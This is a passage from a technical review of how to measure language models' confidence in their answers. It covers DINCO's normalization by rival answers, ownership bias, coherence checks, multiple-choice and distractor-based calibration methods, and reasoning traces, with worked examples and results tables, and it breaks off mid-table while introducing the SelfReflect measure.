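Wang and Stengel-Eskin checked this first. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. For each question, they measured P(True) for the model's answer and for its rivals, corrected for overlapping answers, and added up the values.

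The totals could have followed one of three patterns. If the model is suggestible on unfamiliar topics, it should accept many candidates on those questions, so the total should be higher when its answer is wrong. If it can detect gaps in its knowledge, it should reject every candidate on those questions, so the total should be near 0 when its answer is wrong and near 1 when it is right. If its errors are mostly misconceptions, it should accept one wrong answer and reject the rest, so the totals should be similar whether its answer is right or wrong.

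The results were mixed, but the first pattern was the strongest. Many wrong answers had a total near 0, which fits the second pattern. But enough others had very high totals that the mean and median were both higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The same tendency appeared in GPT-4.1's answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models, and in the claims in model-written biographies.

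This is good evidence that total confidence is connected with correctness, but weaker evidence that suggestibility is the cause. A model can't rate a claim unless the claim is in the prompt, so the study has no condition without suggestion. A general habit of answering "yes" when unsure would produce the same totals. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also used correctness as a stand-in for knowledge, although some right answers are lucky guesses. DINCO requires only that the connection exists, whatever its cause.

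### How DINCO calculates confidence

DINCO first needs rivals that the model might find plausible. It uses *beam search* to find them, because sampling is inefficient and keeps returning the most likely answer. Beam search extends several high-probability beginnings of an answer in parallel, which produces distinct answers that the model is likely to give. The prompt asks the question without mentioning wrong answers. For models available only through a company's interface, DINCO approximates beam search by taking the main answer, swapping one token for another likely one and letting the model finish the new answer.

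Some of these rivals may be correct. They are called "distractors" only because they compete with the main answer, and the method works the same way if the main answer is wrong.

The model then rates each candidate separately, using P(True) in most experiments. Some rivals repeat one another and others are compatible with the main answer, so adding up the ratings would overcount. To correct for this, a second, small model trained to judge whether one statement implies or contradicts another supplies two weights for each rival. The uniqueness weight is one divided by the number of candidates in the set that imply the rival, counting the rival itself, so two wordings of one answer get about a half each. The contradiction weight is the probability that the rival and the main answer contradict each other, averaged over both directions of comparison.

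The normalized confidence is

$$\frac{r_0}{\max\left(1,\; r_0+\sum_i r_i\,u_i\,k_i\right)}$$

where *r₀* is the rating of the main answer, *rᵢ* the rating of a rival, *uᵢ* its uniqueness weight and *kᵢ* its contradiction weight. The division rests on an assumption about suggestibility, namely that it multiplies the model's underlying confidence in every answer to a question by about the same factor. If the underlying confidences add up to one, the ratings add up to that factor, and dividing by their sum removes it. The minimum of 1 in the denominator covers cases where the model believes none of the candidates. Without it, a main answer rated 0.2 with no credible rivals would rise to 1.

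One of the paper's examples is a question about what a character in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights* keeps in her cello case. Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" and rated this answer 1.00. It also gave 1.00 to a bomb and to a stash of drugs, and 0.92 to a set of keys. "A jar of pickles" and "A jar of pickled gherkins" had uniqueness weights of about 0.5 each. "A secret weapon" had a contradiction weight of only 0.10, since a gun could be one. The weighted total was 5.91, which reduced the confidence in "A gun" from 1.00 to 0.17. The reference answer is "A machine gun", so a lenient grader might accept the model's answer, but the ratings suggest that the answer was a guess.

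Finally, DINCO averages the normalized confidence with self-consistency. These measure different things, because the answer a model is most likely to produce is often not the one it rates highest. In the preliminary study, the two answers matched on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

### Three worked cases

The table applies the formula to three sets of invented ratings, with every weight equal to 1.

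| | Main answer | Rivals | Total | Normalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several believable answers | 0.90 | 0.60, 0.30 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| One believable answer, correct | 0.95 | 0.05, 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| One believable answer, wrong | 0.95 | 0.05 (the truth) | 1.00 | 0.95 |

In the first case, the model accepts too many answers, and normalization cuts its confidence almost in half. In the second, it rejects both rivals, and its confidence barely drops. Without the rivals, P(True) would have given the two answers similar scores, 0.90 and 0.95.

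The last case is a confident error, which DINCO does not discount. Suppose the main answer for the capital of Australia is Sydney, rated 0.95, and the rival is Canberra, rated 0.05. These ratings are coherent because they sum to 1, so DINCO leaves the 0.95 unchanged. Averaging with self-consistency can then raise the score. If every sample is Sydney, self-consistency is 1 and the final score is (1 + 0.95)/2, or 0.975. The correct answer in the second row, if equally consistent, gets (1 + 0.93)/2, or about 0.97, so the confident error ranks slightly above it.

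DINCO can detect a consistent error only when the model also gives high ratings to other answers. Models sometimes repeat one answer in every sample and still rate its rivals highly when asked about them. But if a model rates only a single popular mistake highly, the sum of its ratings doesn't reveal the error.

### Comparisons with other signals

Wang and Stengel-Eskin limited each method that uses repeated calls to ten. DINCO used five for rivals and five for self-consistency samples. The table shows AUROC for two sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA, and for GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA. Sequence probability is the probability of the whole answer, computed from its tokens.

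| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.817 | 0.862 | 0.644 | 0.617 |
| Self-consistency | 0.785 | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.748 |
| Sequence probability | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.773 |
| P(True), normalized by rivals | 0.853 | 0.880 | 0.729 | 0.662 |
| DINCO | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.786 | 0.762 |

Comparing P(True) before and after normalization gives the clearest evidence about rival answers, because nothing else changes. Normalization raises AUROC for all four models, by between 0.018 and 0.085. It also raises AUROC for three smaller models on TriviaQA (by 0.019 for Llama-3.2-3B and by nearly 0.09 for both Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B) and for Qwen3-32B on biomedical questions (from 0.801 to 0.828). A model's ratings of the rivals therefore add information to its rating of its own answer. These comparisons use the version of P(True) that shows the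 model only one candidate. The baselines did not include Kadavath and colleagues' other version, which shows the model several of its own sampled answers before it judges one and might already capture part of the gain.

How normalized P(True) compares with the other signals depends on the questions. Used alone, it outperforms self-consistency on TriviaQA for every model tested, but it falls below self-consistency on SimpleQA, where DINCO does better than self-consistency only because it averages the two signals. Plain sequence probability scored slightly higher than DINCO on SimpleQA (0.800 against 0.786 for GPT-4.1), although the difference was not statistically significant. Sequence probability also requires no model calls beyond the one that produces the answer, while DINCO requires many. However, it works only for short answers with a standard wording, and it was much worse calibrated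 for GPT-4.1, with an ECE of 0.263 compared with 0.089 for DINCO.

Extra computation does not explain DINCO's lead over self-consistency on TriviaQA. With Qwen3-8B, DINCO used 32% more computation than ten samples, but self-consistency still trailed it with 100 samples. Part of the reason is that self-consistency produces many ties. Two randomly chosen questions had the same self-consistency score 27% of the time with the standard budget and 17% with 100 samples. The figure was 33% for P(True) and 0.2% for DINCO. Many of the tied P(True) scores were at the very top of the scale, so even the strictest usable threshold let through 24% of the wrong answers. DINCO could rank answers within that group by how strongly the model also accepted their rivals.

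Without the weights, the AUROC of normalized P(True) with Qwen3-8B dropped from 0.853 to 0.778, below the 0.817 of P(True) without normalization. A method that ignores duplicates can count four wordings of one correct answer as four competing answers, which lowers that answer's score.

For longer texts, DINCO's advantage was in calibration. Wang and Stengel-Eskin split biographies written by two models into single claims and generated rivals for each claim. With Qwen3-8B, DINCO and self-consistency ranked the claims about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.767 and 0.771, while normalized P(True) alone ranked them worse, at 0.681. DINCO's calibration error was less than half that of self-consistency (0.076 compared with 0.162).

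These comparisons don't include semantic entropy as a baseline, although the self-consistency baseline groups answers by meaning. The main comparisons also lack a simple average of self-consistency and P(True) without normalization, which would show how much the rivals add to those two signals. An analysis of different budgets gives some evidence that the rivals help, since results were worse when the whole budget went to samples and none to rivals. But no analysis controls for question difficulty, so a high total may only mean that a question is obscure to every model.

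### When the model lists rivals on request

Beam search and P(True) both require token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore tested a version of DINCO that uses only text. They asked the model for its ten best guesses, then used a separate prompt for each guess to ask how confident the model was in it, as a percentage.

With GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, this version had an AUROC of 0.605, far below the 0.750 of self-consistency. Including self-consistency in the average did not help, since the normalized percentages alone had an AUROC of 0.607. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, at 0.697, but was still below its self-consistency score of 0.748. Calibration error, however, was lower than for self-consistency with both models, at 0.161 versus 0.220 for GPT-4.1 and 0.079 versus 0.170 for Gemini. Dividing by a large total reduces inflated confidence whether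 or not it separates right answers from wrong ones.

This version changes both the source of the rivals and the form of the ratings. When Qwen3-8B stated percentages on TriviaQA but the rivals still came from beam search, DINCO had an AUROC of 0.857, only slightly below the 0.879 it reached with P(True). That result does not establish that the lists caused the problem here, because GPT-4.1 may use percentages differently from Qwen, and SimpleQA is much harder than TriviaQA.

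The percentages can become useless if a model gives nearly all the candidate answers high ratings. For example, one question asks how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia, and the correct answer is three. In the text-only version, GPT-4.1 answered "2" and listed the other whole numbers up to 10 as alternatives. When asked about each number separately, it gave eight of the ten 100% and the other two 80%. Normalization correctly reduced its confidence in "2" to 0.10. But if a model responds like this to many questions, including some that it answers correctly, its right and wrong answers will get nearly the same score. In the version with token probabilities, GPT-4.1's ratings on this question ranged from 0.12 for 22 years to 0.90 for three years.

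A user of a closed model can easily get a list of plausible rival answers, but may not get ratings precise enough to be worth comparing. For GPT-4.1, ten ordinary samples were a better guide to which answers were right.

### Adding up confidence over four options

With multiple-choice questions, researchers don't have to find rival answers or remove duplicates, because the options are fixed and only one is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on questions from MMLU. The models saw all four options but rated one at a time. The researchers presented each option once as an answer the model had just given and once as an answer in the user's message. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very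 high".

The four ratings should add up to 100%. Averaged over the six models, they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the form of confidence, when the answers were presented as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. At 315%, the three wrong options would average 72% even if the correct one always received 100%. All four options were in view throughout, so showing the alternatives was not enough to make the ratings coherent.

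On average, the models gave an answer 16 to 27 percentage points more confidence when it was presented as their own than when it came from the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias", and they also found it in GPT-5.2, at 8 to 22 points. It complicates the idea of suggestibility, because models that simply credited whatever other people put to them would trust the user's answers more. That would resemble sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the people they talk to. The researchers interpret the bias as a sign that a model treats having given an answer as a reason to believe it. But they tried all four options in turn, so they had written most of the model's "own" answers into the conversation. The bias therefore depends on where an answer appears in the conversation, and the model need not have chosen it.

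Totals above 100% for the user's answers still fit suggestibility, but the inflation clearly depends on who appears to be making the claim as well as on how much the model knows. A method that compares a model's answer with its rivals would therefore inflate the answer's rating relative to theirs if it put the answer in the model's own turn and the rivals in the user's. DINCO avoids this by presenting both the main answer and the rivals as "a candidate answer" in the user's message.

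Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide strong evidence, across several ways of measuring confidence, that models accept incompatible answers. However, they report average totals and do not test whether a model is more likely to be wrong on questions with higher totals. The evidence that higher totals predict errors comes from Wang and Stengel-Eskin.

### Judging wrong answers written by another model

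Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found that acceptance depends heavily on how plausible a wrong answer is, so these large totals don't mean that models accept almost anything. They tested Gemma 3 27B, one of the six models in the MMLU study, on 1,929 questions from TriviaQA. GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers to each question. The hard one was close in meaning to the right answer and of the same kind, the easy one was on the right topic but clearly wrong, and the unrelated one came from a different subject.

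Gemma received one answer at a time, labelled as "the candidate's answer", and judged whether it was correct. It then gave its own answer to the question. For comparison, Gemma followed the same procedure with answers it had given earlier.

| Wrong answer shown | Accepted as correct | Replaced by a different answer | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 31% | 75% | 0.31 |
| Easy | 11% | 93% | 0.12 |
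| Unrelated | 2% | 99% | 0.06 |

Gemma rejected more wrong answers as they became less plausible, but it still accepted at least 97% of correct answers in every condition. When it replaced a wrong answer, the new one was correct 83% to 89% of the time. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, nearly twice the rate for the hard wrong answers from GPT-4o.

The 59% does not show that Gemma is biased towards its own mistakes, because the answers were not labelled as its own and the two figures come from different sets of questions. Gemma's own wrong answers exist only for questions that it got wrong, whereas GPT-4o wrote wrong answers for all 1,929 questions, most of which Gemma had answered correctly. Wrong answers are easier to reject on questions the model can answer.

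A test of distractor awareness would try to measure that difference in knowledge. If Gemma rejects hard wrong answers mainly on questions it can answer correctly, then whether it rejects a supplied distractor should help predict whether its own answer is correct. Kumaran and colleagues pool the questions that Gemma got right with those it got wrong, so their comparison does not test this prediction. It does show that Gemma's ratings of wrong answers vary a great deal and in the right direction, which the prediction requires.

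The study also provides tentative evidence of the ownership bias. Gemma accepted 59% of its errors when the prompt introduced its answers as "The candidate's answer", and 68% in a larger experiment with about 7,200 questions, where the prompt used "Your answer". The smaller experiment used only a subset of these questions, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

### Coherence in newer models

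DINCO depends on models being incoherent, and newer models may be less so. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, by asking for related probabilities in separate calls. The models almost always passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of exclusive possibilities add up to one. If they were as coherent about recalled facts, DINCO's totals would stay close to 1 and normalization would change little. But the prompts contained all the evidence a model needed, such as inspection logs and the track records of news sources. Suggestibility is supposed to arise when a model lacks information, so it could persist on obscure trivia even in models that pass these checks.

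Potash also used a more demanding check, the law of total probability. Under this law, a claim's probability must equal its average probability across all possible cases, weighted by how likely each case is.

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to a news source being careful. It assigns a report a 90% probability of being true if the source is careful and 40% if the source is careless. These figures imply that the probability that the report is true is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. If the model assigns 85% when asked about the report directly, its estimates are inconsistent.

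In each of the seven models, larger conflicts went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large where the conflict exceeded 0.5 on the log-odds scale as where it was 0.1 or less. The invented example, with a conflict of about 0.64, would fall into the first group. Potash points out that part of this relation is arithmetic, because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Similarly, if a model gives the rival answers Canberra and Sydney 90% each, at least one of the ratings must be badly wrong.

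However, a conflict does not show which judgment to trust. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure implied by the separate judgments was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64% of large conflicts. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. Large conflicts were also rare in the two most coherent models, with two in 130 comparisons for GPT-6.1 Sol and four in 130 for Claude Opus 5.5. Both models still made errors when their judgments agreed.

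## Experiments that put alternatives before the model first

DINCO rates each candidate answer in a separate prompt, which takes many model calls. Another approach needs fewer calls because it shows the model several candidates at once, before it answers or states its confidence. This resembles the psychology experiments in which people wrote down reasons against their answers, and some researchers who tried it on language models cite such work as their inspiration. The candidates can come from the model itself, from another model or from a fixed list of labels. Their source affects what an experiment can show, because a list that contains the right answer makes the question easier as well as making the model consider alternatives.

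### A model's own samples and guesses

Kadavath and colleagues tested a version of P(True) in which the model sees several sampled answers before judging a proposed answer. In one prompt, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the "brainstormed ideas" are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The model then judges whether James Monroe is correct. Including such a list clearly improved the Brier score on all the short-answer tasks, compared with showing only the proposed answer. It helped less with computer programs and worked solutions to mathematics problems.

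The improvement could come from weighing the alternatives, if including Jefferson's name leads the model to assign Monroe a lower probability. It could also come from counting, because Jefferson appears twice in the list and Monroe once. Kadavath and colleagues note that this makes the prompt resemble a small self-consistency test. A list that named each answer only once would help separate the two explanations.

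Tian and colleagues asked models to write one, two or four guesses in a single response, with a probability for each, and took the guess with the highest probability as the model's answer. The table shows how ECE changed from one guess to four. SciQ contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
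| SciQ | 0.234 → 0.065 | 0.201 → 0.056 | 0.204 → 0.048 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.389 → 0.203 | 0.350 → 0.198 | 0.345 → 0.274 |
| TriviaQA | 0.068 → 0.054 | 0.024 → 0.041 | 0.072 → 0.072 |

Asking for four guesses improved calibration where the models had been badly overconfident, but made little difference on TriviaQA, where they had not been. Much of the gain came from lower confidence overall, which researchers can achieve without asking for alternatives. When Tian and colleagues rescaled ChatGPT's probabilities on SciQ using questions with known answers, the expected calibration error was 0.084 with one guess and 0.051 with four, a difference of 0.033, compared with 0.169 before rescaling.

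They also measured how accurate a model is on the questions where it is most confident, averaged over every possible cut-off. This measure is closer to what a user needs when deciding which answers to trust, although it depends on overall accuracy as well as on ranking. Across five models and three question sets, asking for four guesses instead of one raised it in five cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in nine, including all five models on TruthfulQA.

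### Probabilities that add up without revealing doubt

When a model writes several probabilities in one response, each number depends on the text before it. After writing 0.90 for its first guess, the model can write 0.10 for the second without judging that answer, because the numbers in such lists usually add up to one.

Suppose a model rates each possible answer separately. For the capital of Australia, it gives 0.90 to Canberra and 0.05 to Sydney. For an obscure actor's birth year, it gives 0.90 to 1980 and 0.85 to 1990. The birth-year ratings show that the model does not know the answer, and normalizing them would cut its confidence in 1980 to 0.51. If the model instead rates both answers in one response, it may give 0.90 and 0.10 on each question, and the ratings would no longer distinguish the two cases.

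The order in which the model writes its guesses and probabilities also matters. In Tian and colleagues' main prompt, the model writes its first guess and that guess's probability, which is the one scored, before it writes any alternatives. They also tested a version with ChatGPT in which the model wrote all its guesses before any probabilities. If seeing the alternatives improved calibration, this version should have done better. With four guesses, its expected calibration error (ECE) was twice as high on SciQ (0.130 against 0.065), higher on TruthfulQA (0.270 against 0.203) and about the same on TriviaQA (0.050 against 0.054).

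### Four options, one of them right

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) had nine models answer factual questions in two formats. In the open format, the model wrote an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. In the other, it chose between the right answer and three wrong ones, listed in random order. GPT-4o-mini had written the wrong answers to be plausible and of the right type, such as dates for a question about a date. Chhikara told the models in the prompt that the right answer was among the options.

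On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. Every model became more accurate on all three question sets, and ECE fell in 25 of the 27 combinations of model and question set. These figures come from a June 2025 preprint. The version Chhikara published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has the same headline results, with relative gains in accuracy of up to 460% and reductions in ECE of up to 90%.

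Chhikara presents the options as a counterpart to asking people to consider the opposite. But the options also give away the answer to anyone who can recognize it, and a quarter of the time to anyone who guesses. A model that knows 35% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options scores

$$0.35 + 0.65 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.51$$

The next table describes an invented model that states 80% confidence on every question, whatever the format, so its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

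| What the model does when it does not know | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a wrong answer (no options) | 35% | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Guesses among four options | 51% | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| Rules out two distractors, then guesses | 68% | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Reaches GPT-4o's accuracy with options | 73% | 0.07 | 0.5 |

ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.07 with no gain in self-knowledge, so better accuracy alone could account for nearly all of GPT-4o's improvement. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If the published ECE and accuracy figures cover the same questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was at most 80% without options and at least 70% with them. It therefore fell by no more than about 10 points, while accuracy rose by 38.

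The two exceptions, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo on TriviaQA, fit this account. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 90% to 96%, but its ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara attributes this to options inflating confidence on easy questions. Overconfidence alone cannot produce an ECE of 0.083, because a model that is right 96% of the time can exceed its own accuracy by only about 4 points on average. GPT-4o must have been underconfident on some questions, as would happen if its confidence hardly changed while the options raised its accuracy above it.

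GPT-4o did much better than the 51% expected from guessing, so it could evidently reject many of the distractors. However, another model generated these to be tempting, and they may not have included the mistakes GPT-4o itself would make. Chhikara describes a leading model that named Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 winner of the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, with 93% confidence, when the winner was Michio Sugeno. If Hinton is not among the four options, the list rules out the model's answer, and the model can pick Sugeno even if it would have confidently answered Hinton without the list.

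Answer options can also leak this kind of information into confidence scores. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined why some ordinary chat models ranked their answers by confidence surprisingly well on two multiple-choice exams. The models tended to state 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it was not, they chose the closest option and stated 85%. Because a missing answer signalled a mistake, their AUROC was higher than it could have been on open questions.

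The preprint of *Mind the Confidence Gap* reports no AUROC, so it does not show whether showing a model the answer options helps it separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration is a poor substitute for AUROC, even on multiple-choice questions. Plaut et al. (2025) found in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* that the probabilities of chat models could be badly calibrated and still indicate when a model should decline to answer.

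A fairer test would keep the model's open answer fixed, show the model alternative answers chosen without an answer key, and ask how confident it is in its original answer. It would also include lists in which every option is wrong, because a user doesn't know the right answer and so can't make sure it is listed. Such lists have a drawback, though, since Kadavath and colleagues found that even their largest model was biased against choosing "none of the above", and 20 worked examples in the prompt did not help.

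### When a misleading statement changes the answer

CaliDist (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) meets part of this requirement. It keeps the model's original answer and tests whether misleading text can move the model away from it. The method works on classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In these tasks, a fixed set of labels provides the alternative answers, and nobody needs to know which label is right.

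The model first chooses a label and gives a confidence *p*. CaliDist then repeats the question with added text that favours a different label, usually once for each label the model did not choose. The text may be an assertion ("Wikipedia claims the answer is ..."), a question ("Do you think the answer could be ...?") or a misleading remark inside the passage that the model has to classify. From the *k* new answers and their confidences *pⱼ*, the method computes

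$$\mu=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,\text{changed}}p_j \qquad \delta=\left|\,p-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}p_j\,\right| \qquad \lambda=\frac{1-\mu}{\delta+\epsilon}$$

where *μ* counts changed answers, weighted by confidence, *δ* is the shift in average confidence, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high *λ* is supposed to mean that the answer is reliable. CaliDist rescales *λ* to run from 0 to 10, turns it into a factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies the original confidence by that factor.

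Suppose the model answers "contradicts" with a confidence of 0.90. Given one misleading statement, it changes its answer, with a confidence of 0.80, and given the other, it keeps its original answer, with a confidence of 0.70. Then *μ* is 0.40, *δ* is 0.15 and *λ* is 4. If neither statement changes the answer and the average confidence falls only to 0.87, *λ* is about 33.

On seven classification tasks and six models, Jawad and Caragea report that average ECE fell from 23% to 7%. Part of this improvement comes from fitting, because CaliDist uses 200 labelled examples per task to learn how to convert *λ* into a factor, whereas the unadjusted confidences and the self-consistency baselines use none. Temperature scaling, which also learns from labelled examples, is a fairer comparison. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced average ECE from 0.152 to 0.074, while CaliDist reduced it to between 0.041 and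 0.045, depending on the type of misleading text. The two methods had almost identical average Brier scores on this model. For Qwen3-8B, temperature scaling hardly helped, leaving ECE at 0.241, while CaliDist reduced it to between 0.038 and 0.052.

AUROC is better evidence that a model's resistance to distraction is linked to its being right. Jawad and Caragea report AUROC for Qwen3-8B on four tasks, using the assertions.

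| | Original confidence | Self-consistency | CaliDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from scientific texts | 0.638 | 0.527 | 0.683 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.700 | 0.505 | 0.776 |
| Topics of Yahoo questions | 0.606 | 0.534 | 0.707 |
| Paraphrases on Twitter | 0.541 | 0.521 | 0.640 |

CaliDist improved the ranking on every task, by 0.044 to 0.101, while self-consistency was close to chance. Misleading statements thus provided information that repeated sampling did not, as a measure of distractor awareness would have to. However, the evidence comes from one small model, with no control for difficulty, and some passages may be ambiguous enough for an assertion to sway any model.

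The method also measures whether the model recognizes the right answer, as well as whether it resists wrong ones. If the original label is right, every statement pushes the model towards an error, but if it is wrong, one of the statements names the right label, and the model may switch because it recognizes it. In both cases a change of answer is a sign that the original was wrong, so a user doesn't need to tell the two effects apart. The distinction matters for open questions, where a list of rivals may not include the right answer and the model would then have no right answer to recognize.

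The method helped much less when commercial models stated their confidence in words or numbers. Average ECE on three tasks went from 0.119 to between 0.109 and 0.122 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.127 to between 0.123 and 0.130 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The formula for *λ* may partly explain this. If every statement changes the answer and the model states 0.90 each time, *μ* is 0.90 but *δ* is 0. Dividing 0.10 by the tiny *ε* then gives a very large *λ*, so an answer that the model always abandons looks more reliable than one that it always keeps with slightly varying confidence. This case is more likely with stated confidences because they often repeat the same round number.

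Suggestibility could explain why a misleading statement affects a model more when the model is wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin cite Yadkori and colleagues (2024), among others, for the underlying idea. On this view, repeating a wrong answer in the prompt should influence a model more on questions it cannot answer than on those it can. The CaliDist results fit this prediction, since they link changed answers to errors.

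The size of the change is more informative than the model's confidence afterward. According to *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts*, correct information in the prompt made models more accurate and more confident, but misleading information often produced confident, wrong answers. A user who sees only the second answer has no warning. CaliDist can detect the problem because it also has the answer the model gave before reading the statement.

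### Reasoning by elimination

If a model can recognize the wrong options, it should reach the right answer by ruling them out. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, asked GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Falcon to reason towards the wrong options on multiple-choice questions. On four sets of commonsense and science questions, this was always less accurate than reasoning directly towards the correct answer.

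The two strategies also agreed with each other less often than repeated runs of the same strategy did. A model could therefore choose an option when asked for the right answer and reject the same option when asked for the wrong ones. This incoherence resembles the one that DINCO exploits, and agreement between the strategies might serve as a confidence signal. The accuracy results do not show whether it would, or how an elimination prompt changes the model's internal activations. They also concern models from 2023, before developers trained models specifically to reason.

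### Alternatives in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, or trace, before they answer, and often consider alternatives without a special prompt. Yoon and colleagues compared six of them with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. In 33 of 36 comparisons across six question sets, the reasoning models' stated confidence scored better on every calibration measure. The exceptions were the multiple-choice results in which missing options had inflated the chat models' AUROC.

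On NonambigQA, a set of short factual questions, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its chat counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643), so better answers do not explain the difference. The improvement in ranking was smaller for some other models. On TriviaQA, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5 had a lower ECE than its chat counterpart (0.042 against 0.129) but only a slightly higher AUROC (0.782 against 0.769). The chat model put more than 80% of its answers in the two confidence bins around 85% and 95%, so some of the benefit came from using more of the scale.

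Yoon and colleagues tracked a model's confidence by cutting off its reasoning trace at successive points and making it state its answer and confidence each time. In one example, the model settled on the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes at once and never changed its answer, but its confidence shifted as it weighed that answer against a rival. Its confidence rose when it recalled that Cleisthenes had also created the council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles.

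Over whole question sets, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the trace went on, while the chat models' did not. Removing the parts of a trace where the model explores alternatives, backtracks or checks itself made calibration worse. Chat models improved when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning, but telling a model to reason about its confidence helped only a little. Exploring alternatives therefore contributes to better calibration, but these experiments group it with backtracking and checking, so they don't show how much it contributes alone.

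Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, counted how often such behaviours occur in right and wrong answers. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which also handle images, and had GPT-4o label the behaviours in each trace. The label "hypothesis testing" applies when the model considers alternatives, cases or interpretations. Depending on the benchmark, it appeared in 22% to 52% of traces from reasoning models and 4% to 18% of traces from the other models.

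Traces with hypothesis testing were right only 1 percentage point more often than traces without it. Traces with expressions of doubt were right less often, by 14 points for text models and 16 for models that handle images. These comparisons combine easy and hard questions, and a model may consider alternatives mostly on the hard ones, as in the earlier example of Simpson's paradox.

Nyandwi and colleagues removed this problem by collecting eight traces per question from Qwen3-4B on 250 mathematics problems and comparing traces of the same question. In reasoning mode, considering alternatives was now associated with a statistically significant accuracy gain of 4.8 points. In ordinary mode, the gain was 2.8 points and not significant. Correcting an earlier step was associated with a much larger gain of 26.7 points in reasoning mode.

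One of the strongest predictors in the study was confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning. Text-model traces with this label were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for traces without it. But GPT-4o was given the correct answer when labelling the traces, and could easily have judged confidence to be justified because the answer was right. This makes the figure too circular to compare with an AUROC for a signal that works without an answer key. The label for alternatives is less prone to this problem because it describes what the trace contains, but other judge models agreed with GPT-4o on it only moderately.

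The small effect of considering alternatives is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' results. The label records only that an alternative came up, and in mathematics this may be a second method or a special case rather than a rival answer. In the Cleisthenes trace, the useful information was how the model's confidence changed when it mentioned Pericles and when it rejected him. A trace that mentioned Pericles without deciding whether he was the answer would receive the same label.

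## Studies of whether stated alternatives match sampled answers

A model's list of alternatives is evidence of its uncertainty only if the list resembles the answers the model would give. A model that answers Canberra every time may still name Sydney when asked what else the capital of Australia could be. Researchers can check the resemblance by asking the model the same question many times and comparing its answers with the list.

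If the alternatives a model lists perfectly matched its sampled answers, the list would contain the same information as the samples. It therefore could not reveal a confident error that self-consistency and semantic entropy miss. It would still require less computation, because one response would replace many.

### What makes a summary faithful

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, introduced a measure called SelfReflect, which compares a written summary with the answers a model gives when sampled. An ideal summary is *predictively sufficient*, meaning that a reader of the summary would make the same predictions about the model's next answer as a reader of all the samples:

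$$p(B \mid A_1,\dots,A_N)=p(B \mid S)$$

Here *A₁* to *A_N* are the sampled answers, *S* is the summary and *B* is a further answer from the same model.

SelfReflect tests this one word at a time. It takes a new answer, hides a word and has a second language model assign probabilities to what the word might be, once from the summary and once from 50 samples. The score is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over many hidden words, answers and questions, so lower is better. Kirchhof and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the two sets agree for every hidden word only if the summary is predictively sufficient.

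Suppose again that a model is asked the Australia question ten times and answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The hidden word is the city in a new answer, and the second model assigns each city the probability that the text gives it. In this simplified example, the distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two sets of probabilities equal.

| Text the second model reads | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Distance |
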